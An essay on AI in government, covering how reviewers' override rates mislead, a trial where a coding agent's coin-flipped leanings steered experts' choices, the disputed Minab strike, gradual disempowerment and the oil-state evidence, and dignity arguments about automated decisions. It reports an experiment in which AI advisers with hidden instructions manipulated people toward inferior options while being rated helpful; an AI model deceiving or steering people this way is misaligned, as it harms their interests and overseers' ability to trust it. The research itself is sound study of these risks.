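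The arithmetic also makes it harder to interpret how often people override AI recommendations, one of the warning signs Boudreaux suggested in his RAND interview. This reviewer overrides 39 decisions in 1,000, but so would one who corrected 39 of the machine's errors and reversed none of its correct decisions. A falling rate might mean that staff are thinking less about each case or that the machine is making fewer mistakes. Agreement rates have the same weakness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment, uses one to measure automation bias. Offices could learn more by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Boudreaux's other two signs, how much time people have to decide and how wide the AI's authority has become, are easier to interpret.

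### Judgement calls

All this assumes that a decision has a right answer for the reviewer to find. Many government decisions have none, such as how to measure poverty or whether a training scheme has worked well enough to keep. The human contribution might seem safest in these decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

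Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. Each worked with Anthropic's Claude Code agent and had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants did not know about the coin flip.

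Participants in the trial chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before consulting a model because he worries that he will accept whatever it produces. The trial suggests that this habit offers limited protection.

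The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean there shifted the result by an estimated 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, an agent could largely determine an expert's conclusion by influencing the technical choices that lead to it. This would resemble agenda control, except that the expert would see every option and approve every step.

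The participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and more than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar result from before such agents existed. Researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to estate agents and undergraduates, and the prices swayed the professionals as much as the students. The students admitted this, while the professionals largely denied it and credited their own judgement. An official's written reasons may therefore be poor evidence of who made the decision.

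These results don't show that the analysts did bad work. Both options were reasonable, nobody's farm was at stake, and someone with no strong view may sensibly take a colleague's suggestion. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a flaw, but flexible analysis is unlikely to produce an effect as large as 86 per cent.

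The agent also made the work much better. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A ministry that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would get more flawed analyses. The danger is greater when many ministries use the same model with the same leanings, because their analysts could agree with one another and take this as confirmation. The researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both sides.

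Expertise seems to help people catch an AI's errors more than it helps them resist its influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals attempted the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Both samples are small. The difference makes sense, though, because an expert can spot an invalid solution but has no mistake to find when choosing between two valid ones.

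The agent in that trial argued honestly, and a deceptive one could do more harm. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people received advice from AI on everyday financial and emotional decisions. AI advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of participants still called the basic version of the manipulative adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral one. The participants were members of the public choosing things like fitness trackers, and officials may be warier. Still, a government that asked its staff whether a supplier's system was helpful would learn little about whose interests the system served.

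### The disputed strike in Minab

A serious recent allegation of over-reliance on AI comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

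Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. According to the same report, he also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Even if both replies are true, AI may still have displaced human judgement. Software can work as its makers intended while the people using it trust it too much, and a human can make the final decision without exercising any judgement. But the allegation is unproven, and an old map or out-of-date database could have misled analysts working without AI. The pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that nobody checked them, because many teams can work at once and planners may have reviewed some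 targets long before the war. To find out whether anyone really decided to strike the school, investigators would need to know how long the approving officer spent on that target, how many others that officer had rejected, and whether the warnings reached the person who could have stopped the strike.

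## What changes when a state needs fewer of its citizens

A government that depends on its officers has to allow for the chance that one of them will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the state on this kind of dependence, which they extend well beyond the army. Governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight, staff offices and mostly obey the law without constant force, so they have reason to keep the public reasonably healthy, educated and content. This dependence gives people influence beyond the vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence may matter more than the vote, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

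Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their subjects drove the growth of more inclusive institutions. Governments needed educated workers to compete with industrial rivals and motivated soldiers to fill mass armies, so they paid for schools and extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think a similar need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. On this view, governments granted some rights to secure people's cooperation, and a state that no longer needed that cooperation could stop honoring them.

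That last step is less certain than the history, because institutions often outlive the reasons for creating them. A parliament that first met to approve taxes can keep meeting after the state starts getting its money elsewhere, and its members will want to keep their seats.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so they gain when people are skilled and in work. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could tax the profits from them instead, and training a nurse or treating a sick welder would no longer bring in much revenue. Citizens would lose the bargaining power that comes from funding the state.

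Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 from taxes on wages and household spending. If a general strike stops a quarter of that income, the government loses £20. If those taxes supplied only £10 of every £100, the same strike would cost it £2.50. The government could then hold out much longer against strikers who were just as angry and well organised.

Security forces limit what a government can do in two ways. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that harms it too much risks being overthrown by them, or by others while they stand aside. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, alone or as a unit. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both checks, and might let a state predict a protest and stop it before it grew. They would appeal to rulers because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes, build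 up power of their own or object on principle.

Human soldiers are an unreliable check on a ruler, though. In 1977, government forces in El Salvador's capital attacked a crowd protesting against a fraudulent presidential election and killed as many as fifty people, according to *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016). Soldiers restrain a ruler mainly because the ruler cannot be sure in advance which units will obey. Reliable machines would remove that doubt, even if most soldiers would have obeyed anyway.

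The argument about law concerns what people can understand more than what the state needs. Laws set out what a state owes individuals and how they can hold it to those obligations. People write, interpret and enforce laws, and officials soften them in practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over part of the drafting, interpretation and judging, and fear that the law could become too complex for anyone to use without a machine's help. A tenant or her lawyer would then be unable to read a rule, notice that an official had broken it and say so in court.

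This is the weakest of the three arguments. Few people can follow a modern tax code unaided, and an AI adviser could help a tenant who has never been able to afford a lawyer. Whether it gave her more power or less would depend on who controlled it. If the state wrote the rules and also supplied the only system able to explain them, she would have no independent way to discover a mistake.

### Comfortable or destitute

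Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than before, while their share of influence shrinks. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards would need other AI systems to understand what they oversaw. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than they once did but have little influence over the states around them.

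In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a rich economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. A state might pursue its own survival, treat its citizens as a nuisance or a threat, and remove human judgement from its procedures because it sees that judgement as a security risk.

A state that does not need its people moves from the first condition to the second only if it also has some reason to treat them badly, or at least to resent what they cost. Modern states already support many people who will never work or fight again, such as the very old and the severely disabled, which is some evidence that governments look after more than just the people they need. But those people live among relatives and neighbours whom the state does need, and many of them vote, so their treatment is a poor guide to what would happen if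 nobody had that kind of leverage.

### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the checks and balances that might protect citizens can carry harmful influence just as easily. The state can tax companies that replace workers and share out the money, and public opinion can turn against a state that becomes oppressive. But companies can also use their money to influence the state and the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. An AI company that grew rich by replacing workers could lobby for laws that let it replace more of them, and pay for advertising that made the change seem natural.

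They also argue that fixing a problem in one area can move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every household an income. This replaces lost wages, but households now depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depends on them for revenue, so power shifts from households to the government. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would also give more influence over it to whoever shapes their opinions.

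How far this happens depends on how redistribution works. A minister who can suspend payments to a town that protests has far more power than one who must pay everybody the same sum under a law that courts enforce. Kulveit and colleagues identify a cost of redistribution, but they don't show that it must cancel the benefit. They support their case for mutual reinforcement with plausible mechanisms and historical examples, but don't estimate how strong any of the links are.

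### The evidence from oil

Some governments already live largely on money that few of their citizens helped to earn. Political scientists call these rentier states, usually defined as states that receive the money directly from foreigners and where only a small part of the population does the work that produces it. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as an example of governments that have become more independent of their people. They are the nearest thing to a test of the argument about taxes.

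*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether a country's fuel and mineral exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. It used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the year and the country's earlier score. In this model, relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowers a country's score by about 1.5 points.

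Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Ross points out that farming employs many more people and sends less money directly to the treasury. This fits the idea that governments behave worse when they can fund themselves without their citizens. El Salvador fits it less well, since its main export in 1977 was coffee, which takes many workers to pick, and coffee prices had been rising by an average of 41 per cent a year before the fraudulent election. There, control of the money seems to have mattered more than how many people it took to earn it.

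Ross also tried to find out how oil hinders democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes became more democratic. But including those taxes in the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, and the benefit of taxation disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. Adding military spending reduced the effect of oil by 6 per cent. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxpayers there had ever demanded accountability in return. Heavy taxes had led to rural revolts, but not to pressure for democracy. So the principle that taxation brings representation, on which Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily in their account of revenue, explains only a modest part of oil's apparent effect.

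A bigger problem is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross ran a fixed-effects model, a result he reports in a footnote. This kind of model in effect compares each country with itself over time. That helps separate the effect of oil from other ways in which countries with oil may differ from the rest, such as their colonial history.

Haber and Menaldo (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2011) pressed this objection with data going back to 1800. They too compared countries with their own past, and found no sign that resource wealth made them less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, 19 seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

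*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) then reanalysed the same data and pointed out that looking only at countries with resources leaves out the important comparison with other countries. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states became much more so. The paper also argued that most of the two centuries of data could not show anything about oil's effects, because no country produced economically significant amounts of it before 1918. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. One estimate puts the governments' share of the profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974.

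Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference remained in a fixed-effects model, though its size varied a lot. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 a year per person) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. The timing fits the explanation that governments' new control of the oil money was the cause, but Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove it.

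Researchers still dispute whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and freedom. But Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports a statistical review by Ahmadov that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust, nontrivial harmful effect. Ross concludes that oil helps dictatorships last, while the evidence on whether it weakens existing democracies is mixed. That seems a fair reading, even though he is defending his own thesis. The finding is harder to apply to AI because scholars still disagree considerably about the mechanisms, as Ross (2018) notes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*.

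Caselli and Tesei help explain why the results vary so much. They compared changes in the world price of each country's main export, which few governments can influence, with later changes in its political system. Windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on deeply entrenched dictatorships, whose rulers were already secure. In less secure dictatorships, they made the government more repressive. In Kazakhstan, after the price of oil had doubled over three years, the president signed a law in 2002 that made it harder for political parties to keep their legal status. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year.

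### Norway and its limits

Norway, the standard counterexample, has plenty of oil and remains a stable democracy whatever the oil price. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while industrialising partly on resource revenues, and that oil revenue arguably supported decades of democracy in Venezuela. Ross's first study suggested that oil harms democracy less in rich countries. In its model, a $10 billion annual oil windfall in a country of twenty million people would lower the country's democracy score by 0.93 points out of 10 if the average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

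Norway shows that an established democracy can survive its government gaining a large extra income. But the state still needed its citizens, because fuel exports were worth only about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995, and Norwegians still did most of the country's other work, paid taxes on it and served in the army. There has never been a democracy whose people were economically unnecessary, so Norway provides little evidence about how one would fare.

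AI revenue would also differ from oil revenue in ways that weaken the comparison. Oil money seems to have helped dictators only once their governments controlled it, whereas AI profits go first to companies, most of them in a few countries. Elsewhere, citizens' wages might disappear while the profits replacing them went abroad, which would leave the government poorer rather than more independent. A government that could tax the companies would still depend on them for revenue, and they might demand representation in return. A state that answered to a few companies would not be a democracy, even though Ross's study counted taxes on profits towards the kind of revenue that goes with democracy.

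Other differences suggest that the danger from AI is greater than the oil cases indicate. Oil can replace a country's taxpayers, but not its soldiers or clerks. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on its military before 1979, but strikes by oil workers helped drive out the Shah, and the monarchy's last government collapsed when the army declared itself neutral. With automated oil fields and an automated army, the monarchy would have been much harder to remove. The oil studies best support the argument of Kulveit and colleagues where rulers are already unelected and still insecure. They offer little support for it in democracies, and no country has yet tried to do without taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once.

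### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that a society would slide into this condition without resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, as when companies replace workers, grow richer and lobby for rules that let them replace more. A full account would also include feedback that slows the process. For example, workers who lose their jobs might join a movement that elects a government that restricts the companies.

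The criticism is a little too broad. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI profits and stronger democratic procedures, and they think people can still intervene. But they argue that such measures tend to shift the burden elsewhere or put those who adopt them at a disadvantage to rivals who don't. They mostly leave out the politics that would produce these measures, such as strikes, parties and protest movements. Jedlička is right that this makes the public in their scenario look like onlookers.

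Jedlička expects more resistance to AI, partly because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. History partly supports him. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's resistance includes hunger strikes, attempts to spoil the data that AI systems learn from, and the Writers Guild of America's demands in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks that if enough people believe AI is about to take over their society, they may act to prevent it and so make the forecast wrong.

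Jedlička's "social singularity" is a social upheaval that could result from people expecting a technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances rapidly and transforms the world. The upheaval might come before the technology arrives, or even instead of it. It would have to be strong enough to change how societies develop or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a delayed regulation would not count.

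Jedlička also objects to the assumption that the process would be much the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security, which might cushion the loss of jobs. China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. The United States has left more to its companies. He therefore expects countries to follow different paths, and doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that holds back may lose power to countries that don't. That is possible, but a large bloc could still go its own way for a long time.

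Resistance also depends on people being needed, which is a difficulty for Jedlička. The screenwriters had leverage because studios could not make programmes without scripts. People without jobs cannot stop anything by striking, and a riot is easier to contain if the police are machines that never tire or change sides. The Luddites lost even though every soldier sent against them was human. Jedlička concedes much of this. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. He does not specify when resistance would succeed.

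Much therefore depends on the order of events. Jedlička's account is convincing if AI takes many people's jobs while governments still rely on human police, soldiers and taxpayers, because people would then have both a grievance and the means to press it. If the security forces are automated first, or if generous payments keep most people comfortable until their work no longer matters, Kulveit and colleagues' account is more convincing, because people would lose their leverage before they had much reason to use it.

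Many people already have misgivings about AI. Jedlička cites surveys from 2025 and 2026 that show a public divided over its effects on matters such as jobs, trust and governance. He also thinks many people feel threatened as AI takes on traits they had regarded as distinctively human, such as empathy. He accepts that protests are not yet large enough to halt the spread of AI, but they may grow if people also come to resent its use for surveillance or censorship.

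Such unease makes the public less likely to be wholly passive and gives politicians an issue to campaign on. But someone who worries about AI may still be glad to renew a driving licence in ten seconds, and may care more about prices or immigration on election day. Telling a pollster about the worry is also much easier than going on strike, and a strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers.

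## What a person loses when no human decides their case

Suppose a state still treats its citizens well even though it no longer needs their taxes or labour. Its AI systems decide cases promptly and make fewer mistakes than officials did. One system rejects a woman's claim for a disability benefit. The decision is correct, and a careful official would also have refused the claim, so she has lost no money she was owed. The state may still have wronged her, because no official considered her case.

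The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that letting a machine decide a person's case can be a wrong. Her argument covers high-stakes decisions that belong to people with existing duties to the person concerned, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. It is half about the people whose cases a machine decides and half about the people who let it decide.

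### Why a correct decision might still be a wrong

Susienka starts from a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. People earn appraisal respect through their character or their skill. Recognition respect is due to everyone, and it means giving proper weight, in deciding how to treat someone, to the fact that they are a person. A judge can show it to a defendant she dislikes. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

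1. Those who make life-changing decisions about people owe them recognition respect.
2. Reaching the right answer is not enough to show it. Someone has to adopt the judgement as their own and apply it to this person, aware of what it will do to that person's life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
3. An AI system can pursue goals, but it cannot bear that weight, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
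4. An official who merely reports the system's output does not bear it either.
5. So when a machine decides, the person goes without recognition respect, however accurate the decision.

This differs from the usual complaint that nobody is held responsible for a machine's mistakes. A law that made the ministry pay for every error would address that complaint but would not help the woman who was correctly refused.

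Suppose two women receive identical letters, both correct. An official read one file and a machine processed the other, and neither woman finds out which was hers. Susienka must say that the state wronged the woman whose file the machine processed. Some wrongs leave nobody worse off. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), mention how people treat the bodies of the anonymous dead, which can be undignified without harming anyone. A correct decision can wrong someone in a similar way if the state owed her its attention as well as the right answer.

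Whether it owed her that depends on the second step, which is the most disputable. People can do some of their deciding in advance. Legislators may have thought hard about disabled claimants when they wrote the rules, and added a hardship clause as a result. Huq (2020) similarly argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that designers build human purposes and choices into software long before it is applied to a case. But nobody can consider in advance what is peculiar to one claimant. Susienka's argument is therefore strong when the right treatment depends on details that no rule-maker could foresee, but weak when a rule settles the whole case.

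Susienka also thinks that anyone making a life-changing decision about another person should feel something about it. But the right thing to require seems to be attention, not feeling. A judge in her twentieth year on the bench may feel very little as she passes sentence, yet have read every page and be ready to explain herself to the defendant. He could fairly complain if she had been inattentive, but hardly because she was calm. Human officials can be inattentive too. A housing officer who signs forty refusals in a morning feels the weight of those decisions no more than a machine does, so the argument also counts against much existing human administration.

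Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode, when each person deserves to be judged on their own case. This is true of a crude risk score but less true of a system that reads the whole file, and human officials generalise too. Her better reply to AI enthusiasts is that even a machine capable of moral responsibility would not have the obligations to a defendant that one human being has to another.

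### Worth, rank and capacities

The word "dignity" covers several things, and automation threatens them in different ways.

One meaning of dignity is equal worth, which everyone has regardless of achievement or status. In *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, Orwat (2024) explains that German constitutional law makes this more definite by forbidding the state to treat a person as a mere object of its actions, or in a way that denies the value they have for their own sake. Tamez and Symons point out that technology cannot reduce this kind of worth. Strictly speaking, then, a machine cannot take away a claimant's dignity, though she can lose treatment that respects it.

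Dignity also has an older meaning, which is rank. Romans used *dignitas* for the honour due to someone because of their position, and people still speak of the dignity of an office. Dignity in this sense can rise and fall. Tamez and Symons argue that judges have their standing partly because they give reasons, and that AI could reduce them to overseers of a machine's output. Something like this may already be happening in China. *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, a judge's reply to a paper on AI judges, cites a report that a platform called Phoenix has drafted judgments for judges to review and sign. Courts had used it in more than 15,000 cases, and it had reportedly raised efficiency by nearly 40 per cent.

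A judge's loss of rank does not in itself harm the defendant. Tamez and Symons accept that it might even be good for some social roles to lose dignity, and less formal judges might treat the people in court more kindly. A defendant does lose something if the judge can no longer explain the sentence, although judges already don't explain every ruling and juries deliberate in secret.

Rank matters more when it separates one citizen from another. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to mean the human attention that elites keep while everyone else gets automation, and gives examples from legal services and online content moderation. If a company director could reach an official by phone while a cleaner could reach only a chatbot, the state would be treating them as people of different worth. Sending both to the chatbot would remove that insult, but Susienka would say it denied both of them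 recognition.

Dignity can also mean a life in which people develop and use their human capacities. *Aristotle and AI* (2024) treats making choices as part of the dignity of social, reasoning animals. Susienka also argues that people who hand over hard decisions get less practice at making them and come to feel less responsible for what their society does. A judge who has to sentence a teenager under a harsh law may start to doubt the law, which is less likely if the judge only passes on a computer's decision. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, similarly worries that automated judging would make the law less able to improve how people see moral questions.

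Of the three, capacities are the most exposed to lasting damage, because people can lose them through disuse. But this loss is a prediction, and it depends on how much decision-making governments automate. Using software to issue parking fines does not weaken anyone's moral capacities, and citizens can argue about harsh laws without sentencing anyone themselves.

### Tasioulas and Huq on a right to a human decision

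In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right and has little reason to care whether a doctor or a machine produced it. A defendant has reason to care who sentences him even if a robot judge would be less biased. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas compared the defendant's interest in having a human judge with trial by jury, which people value even if experts would reach better verdicts. He describes a right to have a human make the initial decision, rather than a right to appeal a machine's decision to a human. He also says this right cannot cover every decision.

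Tasioulas argues that a defendant needs an explanation he can understand as a reason for imprisoning him, and someone who can answer for the decision. He also points to reciprocity, since a human judge is a fellow citizen who lives under the same law. A review on the legal site Jotwell describes a similar idea from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, "role-reversibility", which holds that people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. A judge who jails a drunk driver knows that she could be tried for the same offence. Reciprocity matters less in a benefits office, where the official may never need to claim benefits.

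Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, goes further and argues that an AI system could predict a good judge's ruling perfectly and still not produce a valid one, because the prediction would come from patterns in legal texts, whereas a valid decision needs a rationale. This argument is harder to defend for systems that can write out their reasons and revise them when someone objects. It is uncertain whether the reasons they write are the ones that produced the answer, but the same doubt applies to people, since the experts in Anthropic's trial repeated an agent's arguments as their own.

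In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), Tasioulas says these considerations show the potential drawbacks of replacing human judges with AI, but do not prove that doing so would never be proper.

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, although Susienka cites him as another advocate of it. He considers four possible grounds for the right. The first is accuracy, but he argues that machines are mostly more accurate in high-volume decisions where they have enough past data to learn from. The individual's interest in taking part is weaker than it looks, since most defendants take part through a lawyer. A demand for reasons would also count against many human decisions, because states often act without giving any. Any wider benefits to society would be a poor basis for an individual right, and governments could pursue them more directly.

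Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person investigated and found the error. Huq replies that a policy should be judged by all the errors it produces, and that human reviewers may add more errors than they remove, as the housing council's reviewer nearly did. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His reply is stronger now than it was in 2020, because an AI system that can read a letter of complaint and check the records could find many errors like Taylor's.

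None of this answers Susienka, whose concern is decisions that contain no error. Huq suspects that once accuracy and explanation are dealt with, what remains is "little more than an aesthetic preference" for dealing with people. But he admits in a footnote that he has no complete answer to the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on treating them as responsible equals. Huq says only that he does not find the idea compelling. Better software cannot settle this disagreement, which is about whether the state owes people anything beyond good results.

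### A parking fine, a disability benefit and a prison sentence

A camera records a car stopped on a yellow line for forty minutes, and software sends the owner a £60 fine. The council has already defined the offence and set the fine, so nobody needs to judge the driver as an individual. She loses £60 and is annoyed, but requiring a warden to approve each fine would not show her any more respect. If she stopped because her passenger was having a heart attack, somebody should hear her excuse, and a right of appeal would allow that.

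Disability benefits are a more mixed case. Software can check a claimant's age and contributions without slighting her, but when the state judges how far pain limits her work, a refusal often means that it does not believe her account of her own body. She also depends on the money, and Orwat thinks discrimination threatens dignity most where people are dependent or vulnerable. But Teo (2025), drawing on the philosopher Carol Gould, observes in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* that freedom requires material means. A correct payment tomorrow may do more for the claimant's capacities than a sympathetic interview in eight months. The argument from recognition gives her little reason to object if a machine approves her claim, but if it is going to refuse her, she has good grounds to ask for the attention of a person who has read her file.

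A formal human decision may give a person very little, as a plan in Nevada shows. The state intended to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, with at least one human referee reviewing and signing each draft. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly read the transcript in that time. Claimants would formally receive a human decision, but with almost none of what Susienka thinks such a decision is for. This may be why Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed in all its aims, including the protection of dignity, and looks for other ways to support human agency.

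The case for a human judge is strongest when the state sends someone to prison. A prison sentence takes years of a person's life and condemns them publicly. Punishment, deterrence and mercy may point to different sentences, and several could be defensible, so somebody has to choose among them and answer for the choice. The extra cost of a judge is also small compared with what is at stake. If a judge cost £500 more per case than a machine, the difference would be about 27 pence for each day of a five-year sentence.

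A serious drawback of human sentencing, however, is that the sentence can depend on the judge. The US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, which gave judges more discretion. Huq cites a study by Crystal Yang, which found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant could receive six extra months just for being assigned a harsh judge. Tasioulas would accept some variation among reasonable sentences, but a prisoner serving those extra months might not. A narrow range set by guidelines, with a human judge who chooses within it and gives reasons, would keep most of the recognition that a human decision gives the defendant and remove much of the variation between judges.

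### When the human is worse

Officials often humiliate people. Huq describes how it can feel to face an official who ranks you in minutes, airs your failings and may take a dislike to you. This happens even in court. The American judge Richard Posner said he retired partly because of how judges treated people who came without a lawyer. Tamez and Symons say judges often treated them with disdain. A machine does not feel contempt for anyone, and someone applying for help with debt or addiction may be relieved not to have to tell another person about it.

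Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that arguments about flawed humans overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. That is true, but it describes what a good official can do, and a claimant may not get a good official. Only a person can offer recognition or deliberately withhold it. Someone who has mostly been treated with contempt might reasonably give up the chance of recognition to avoid being deliberately denied it.

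Susienka fears that turning to AI because officials are biased or slow means giving up on making them better. This is a sound warning to governments, since a ministry that buys a system has less reason to train its staff. It is less persuasive to someone who needs a decision this month. If a prompt and fair machine is available now and a decent office would take ten years of reform, making claimants wait for the office would be a poor way to respect their dignity. It is more reasonable to demand that the ministry keep reforming the office while it uses the machine.

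A different objection is that dignity adds nothing to respect for autonomy, meaning people's ability to run their own lives. Schopenhauer called dignity "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists". Huq quotes him and cites a survey that found five meanings of "dignity" in US Supreme Court opinions, but he finds "autonomy" just as vague. Much of what people ask for in the name of dignity can be restated as plainer demands, such as a chance to speak, reasons they can understand and a way to contest the result.

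Dignity involves more than respect for a person's present choices. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to make or contest any decision about his care, but a hospital that moved him around like furniture would still wrong him, because his worth is equal to anyone else's. The objection that dignity only means respect for choices does succeed against loose uses of the word, so anyone who says that automation offends dignity should say what the person was owed and did not get.

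Some people would prefer AI to a human decision-maker. In a 2021 poll that Tasioulas cites, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. Susienka reads this as a symptom of mistrust, but she would let people have AI judges if they wanted them, and gives the example of someone from a group that the courts have long treated unfairly. If a defendant can waive his claim to a human decision, the first half of her argument supports offering a choice more than a ban. This does not affect the second half, because he cannot waive other citizens' interest in keeping their own capacity to judge.

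### What people say about being judged by machines

Experiments show that people often think algorithms treat them less fairly than humans do. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made the same decisions. They assumed the algorithm had left out context and so relied on poorer information.

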